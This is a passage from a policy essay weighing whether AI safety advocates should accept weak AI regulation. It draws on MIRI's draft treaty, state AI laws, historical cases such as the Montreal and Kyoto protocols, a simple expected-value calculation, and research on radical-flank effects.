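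Much depends on what the leaders of that majority believe about the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, though they think the real odds are far worse. The coalition cannot form without the United States, and Trump, who has called AI catastrophe a hoax, presumably thinks the odds are better.

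### What this concedes to Hibbard

Yudkowsky's new position is a good deal closer to Hibbard's. He now accepts that persuading the best researchers is not enough and that governments must restrain the others, which he thinks they should do by controlling chips and sending inspectors.

MIRI's draft does not accept that an inspector can recognise a safe AI. Its inspectors would mostly count chips and operations, so they would not have to judge programmers' motives, which Yudkowsky called uncheckable in 2001. The draft is also less democratic than Hibbard's plan. Hibbard trusted elected governments under pressure from a public movement, whereas MIRI's executive council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could block its decisions.

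A halt would also have to include every country with enough chips to build the dangerous system, because any country left out could build it while the others waited. But MIRI does not expect governments to go straight to its treaty. It suggests that the two countries begin by promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and by tracking their own chips. Later they would warn each other before major training runs and test ways of verifying limits. None of these early steps would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but MIRI accepts them because they could lead to a treaty that would. It also notes that the political will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears.

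### The case for refusing a weak law

The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants strict controls on technology companies, has argued most directly for refusing partial measures. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn against "weak regulation that serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior", which they consider as harmful as no regulation. They want companies to disclose more, but they also want tests before release and bans on the worst uses of AI. They fear that politicians who have passed a disclosure law will think they have dealt with the problem.

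Brennan and colleagues use facial recognition as their example. In 2019 campaigners wanted to ban police from using it, and several technology companies switched from opposing regulation to supporting a mild version. Washington state then passed a law with Microsoft's backing. Brennan and colleagues dismiss the law as optional audits and consultation, which is a little harsh, since it generally required police to get a warrant before using the technology for continuous surveillance. The campaign also continued after the law passed. The state law was weak but left room for stronger local ones, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies, including the sheriff's office, from using facial recognition.

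A weak law can also delay a stronger one for decades. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new safety tests. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but in 1991 a court threw out most of it because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome option. Congress did not overhaul the act until 2016, 40 years after passing it. With the same delay, an AI law passed in 2027 would not be overhauled until 2067.

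The AI Now Institute's objection is strongest when a weak federal law also overrides state laws. Its *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* urges people to reject federal standards that "effectively function as a moratorium" on stricter state rules. In Washington state, such a clause could have stopped King County.

### The case for taking it

The House Democrats' AI commission complained that the federal draft of June 2026 "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock, who also opposed the draft as written, thought this might well be true but asked which bill did meet it. Most of the alternatives he had seen in Congress were inoffensive proposals to consult people about voluntary schemes. He worried that critics who rejected the whole approach did not see the urgency, and wrote that doing nothing indefinitely was "no longer a defensible course of action". Even a modest law would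 give an agency some practice and legal powers that Congress could add to.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, took a similar view of California's SB 53. Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, called the signing "a landmark moment" but added that more work remained. Less than three weeks later the institute organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so welcoming a mild law evidently did not stop it from seeking stronger measures.

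The law's sponsors were not satisfied either. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues described the California, New York and Illinois laws as the country's three strongest "(so far)". They asked AI companies to negotiate a common limit on their pace that outsiders could verify, and said this should not replace government action. But these five legislators had worked on AI for years and were the least likely to be falsely reassured by passing these laws. The danger is greater among colleagues who voted for the bills and then turned to other issues.

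Existing laws can also strengthen advocates' position in later negotiations. After the Illinois House passed its audit bill in May 2026, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had backed all three state laws, said that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books", according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Obernolte was then offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. About a week later, he and Trahan released a draft that included outside audits. They had been negotiating for months, so the Illinois vote may not be why the draft included audits, but the sequence fits Wisor's explanation.

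Passing a law can also win over some of its opponents. Build American AI, an arm of the industry campaign group Leading the Future, announced its support for the Illinois bill after it passed. It had little to lose by then, but a group that has publicly praised one law will find it somewhat harder to dismiss the next one outright.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose a full law is worth 10 and a partial one is worth 2. If advocates refuse the partial law, they have a 40 per cent chance of getting the full one later and otherwise get nothing, so refusing is worth 4. If they accept, they get the partial law and may later upgrade it to the full one. They should accept if the chance of an upgrade is above 25 per cent and refuse if it is lower. At 30 per cent, for example, accepting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4, while at 20 per cent it is worth only 3.6.

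The decision therefore depends on how much advocates think a weak law reduces the chance of a strong one. In this example, they can tolerate a fall from 40 per cent to 25 per cent but no further. If they agree with Wisor that a weak law makes a strong one more likely, they should accept the weak law even if it does no good by itself.

The choice also depends on the value of the partial law, which could be 0 if it falls short of a safety threshold, or negative if it makes people complacent or overrides better state laws. Refusing is worth 4 in every row of this table.

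| Value of the partial law | Accepting, with a 20% chance of an upgrade | Accepting, with a 30% chance | Chance needed to justify accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 25% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 40% |
| −2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 50% |

An advocate who accepts a law worth −2 has to believe that it will raise the chance of a full law from 40 per cent to more than 50. An increase that large is hard to expect from a law that stops states from acting.

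Advocates who are pessimistic about politics should usually accept partial measures. Refusing is worth only 1.5 if it gives a 15 per cent chance of the full law, so the partial law is better even if nobody ever strengthens it. CSIS found that by June 2026 the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones close to industry practice had passed, which is a reason to estimate a fairly low chance of a full law. The Democrats' victory in November is a reason to raise that estimate, at least for the next two years.

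The calculation so far gives a late law the same value as an early one. Suppose very powerful AI is coming soon enough to halve the value of any full law passed later. Refusing is then worth 2, while accepting with a 20 per cent chance of an upgrade is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.6. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have a reason to accept the weak law. Many of them refuse anyway, which makes sense only if they think the weak law is worth close to nothing, or that accepting it would greatly reduce the chance of a better one.

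### One weak treaty that grew and one that didn't

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a compromise about CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs in a little over a decade. Halving their use would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last for many decades and would have continued to build up. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. Scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

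Several things helped. Within six months of the signing, scientists had firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, could sell substitutes. The negotiators had also planned for the treaty to grow. They required regular scientific reviews and let a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covered, without waiting for each country to ratify the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

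In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries made a similarly modest promise to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, by 2008 to 2012. Supporters hoped deeper cuts would follow, but the United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused targets for a second round. The amendment that set the second round's targets needed so many ratifications that it did not take legal effect until 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

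AI resembles both cases. A few companies make the chips, just as a few made CFCs, but nobody can sell AI developers a harmless substitute for a more capable model. A partial ozone treaty also slowed the damage while governments learned more. If one AI failure could be final, there might be no time to negotiate a stronger agreement.

Advocates can still copy the part of the Montreal Protocol that its negotiators controlled. A weak AI law could let a regulator tighten the rules without a new statute, require a review on a fixed date and leave stronger state laws in place. In the calculation, such clauses raise the chance of an upgrade, and they may be easier to win than a strong rule because they cost companies nothing at first. MIRI's draft treaty has similar provisions. Its technical body could change most definitions unless the council vetoed the change, and its director could tighten key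 limits for thirty days in an emergency.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Safety advocates don't all have to make the same choice. Some can bargain over audits while others demand a worldwide halt, and each side sometimes accuses the other of ruining the cause. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Everyone read about the same moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of another group in the same movement.

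People supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics, such as violence or property destruction. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, so people identified with them more. A radical agenda pursued through ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

That last result applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who have a radical agenda and make no effort to soften it. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they reject the suggestion that it would be smarter not to mention extinction, writing that "the time has passed for playing political games". But they pursue their agenda by writing books and drafting treaties, so the experiments give little reason to expect them to make moderate groups more popular. The experiments don't justify violence either, even leaving aside the harm to its victims. In separate experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer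 and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them.

The experiments also measured what members of the public thought of a group after reading a short description. They did not measure how legislators bargain, and people who refuse a deal may have more influence in that setting. Most safety groups had refused the June 2026 federal draft, so its sponsors had reason to look for new supporters, and they could see how to find some from Bullock's list of changes.
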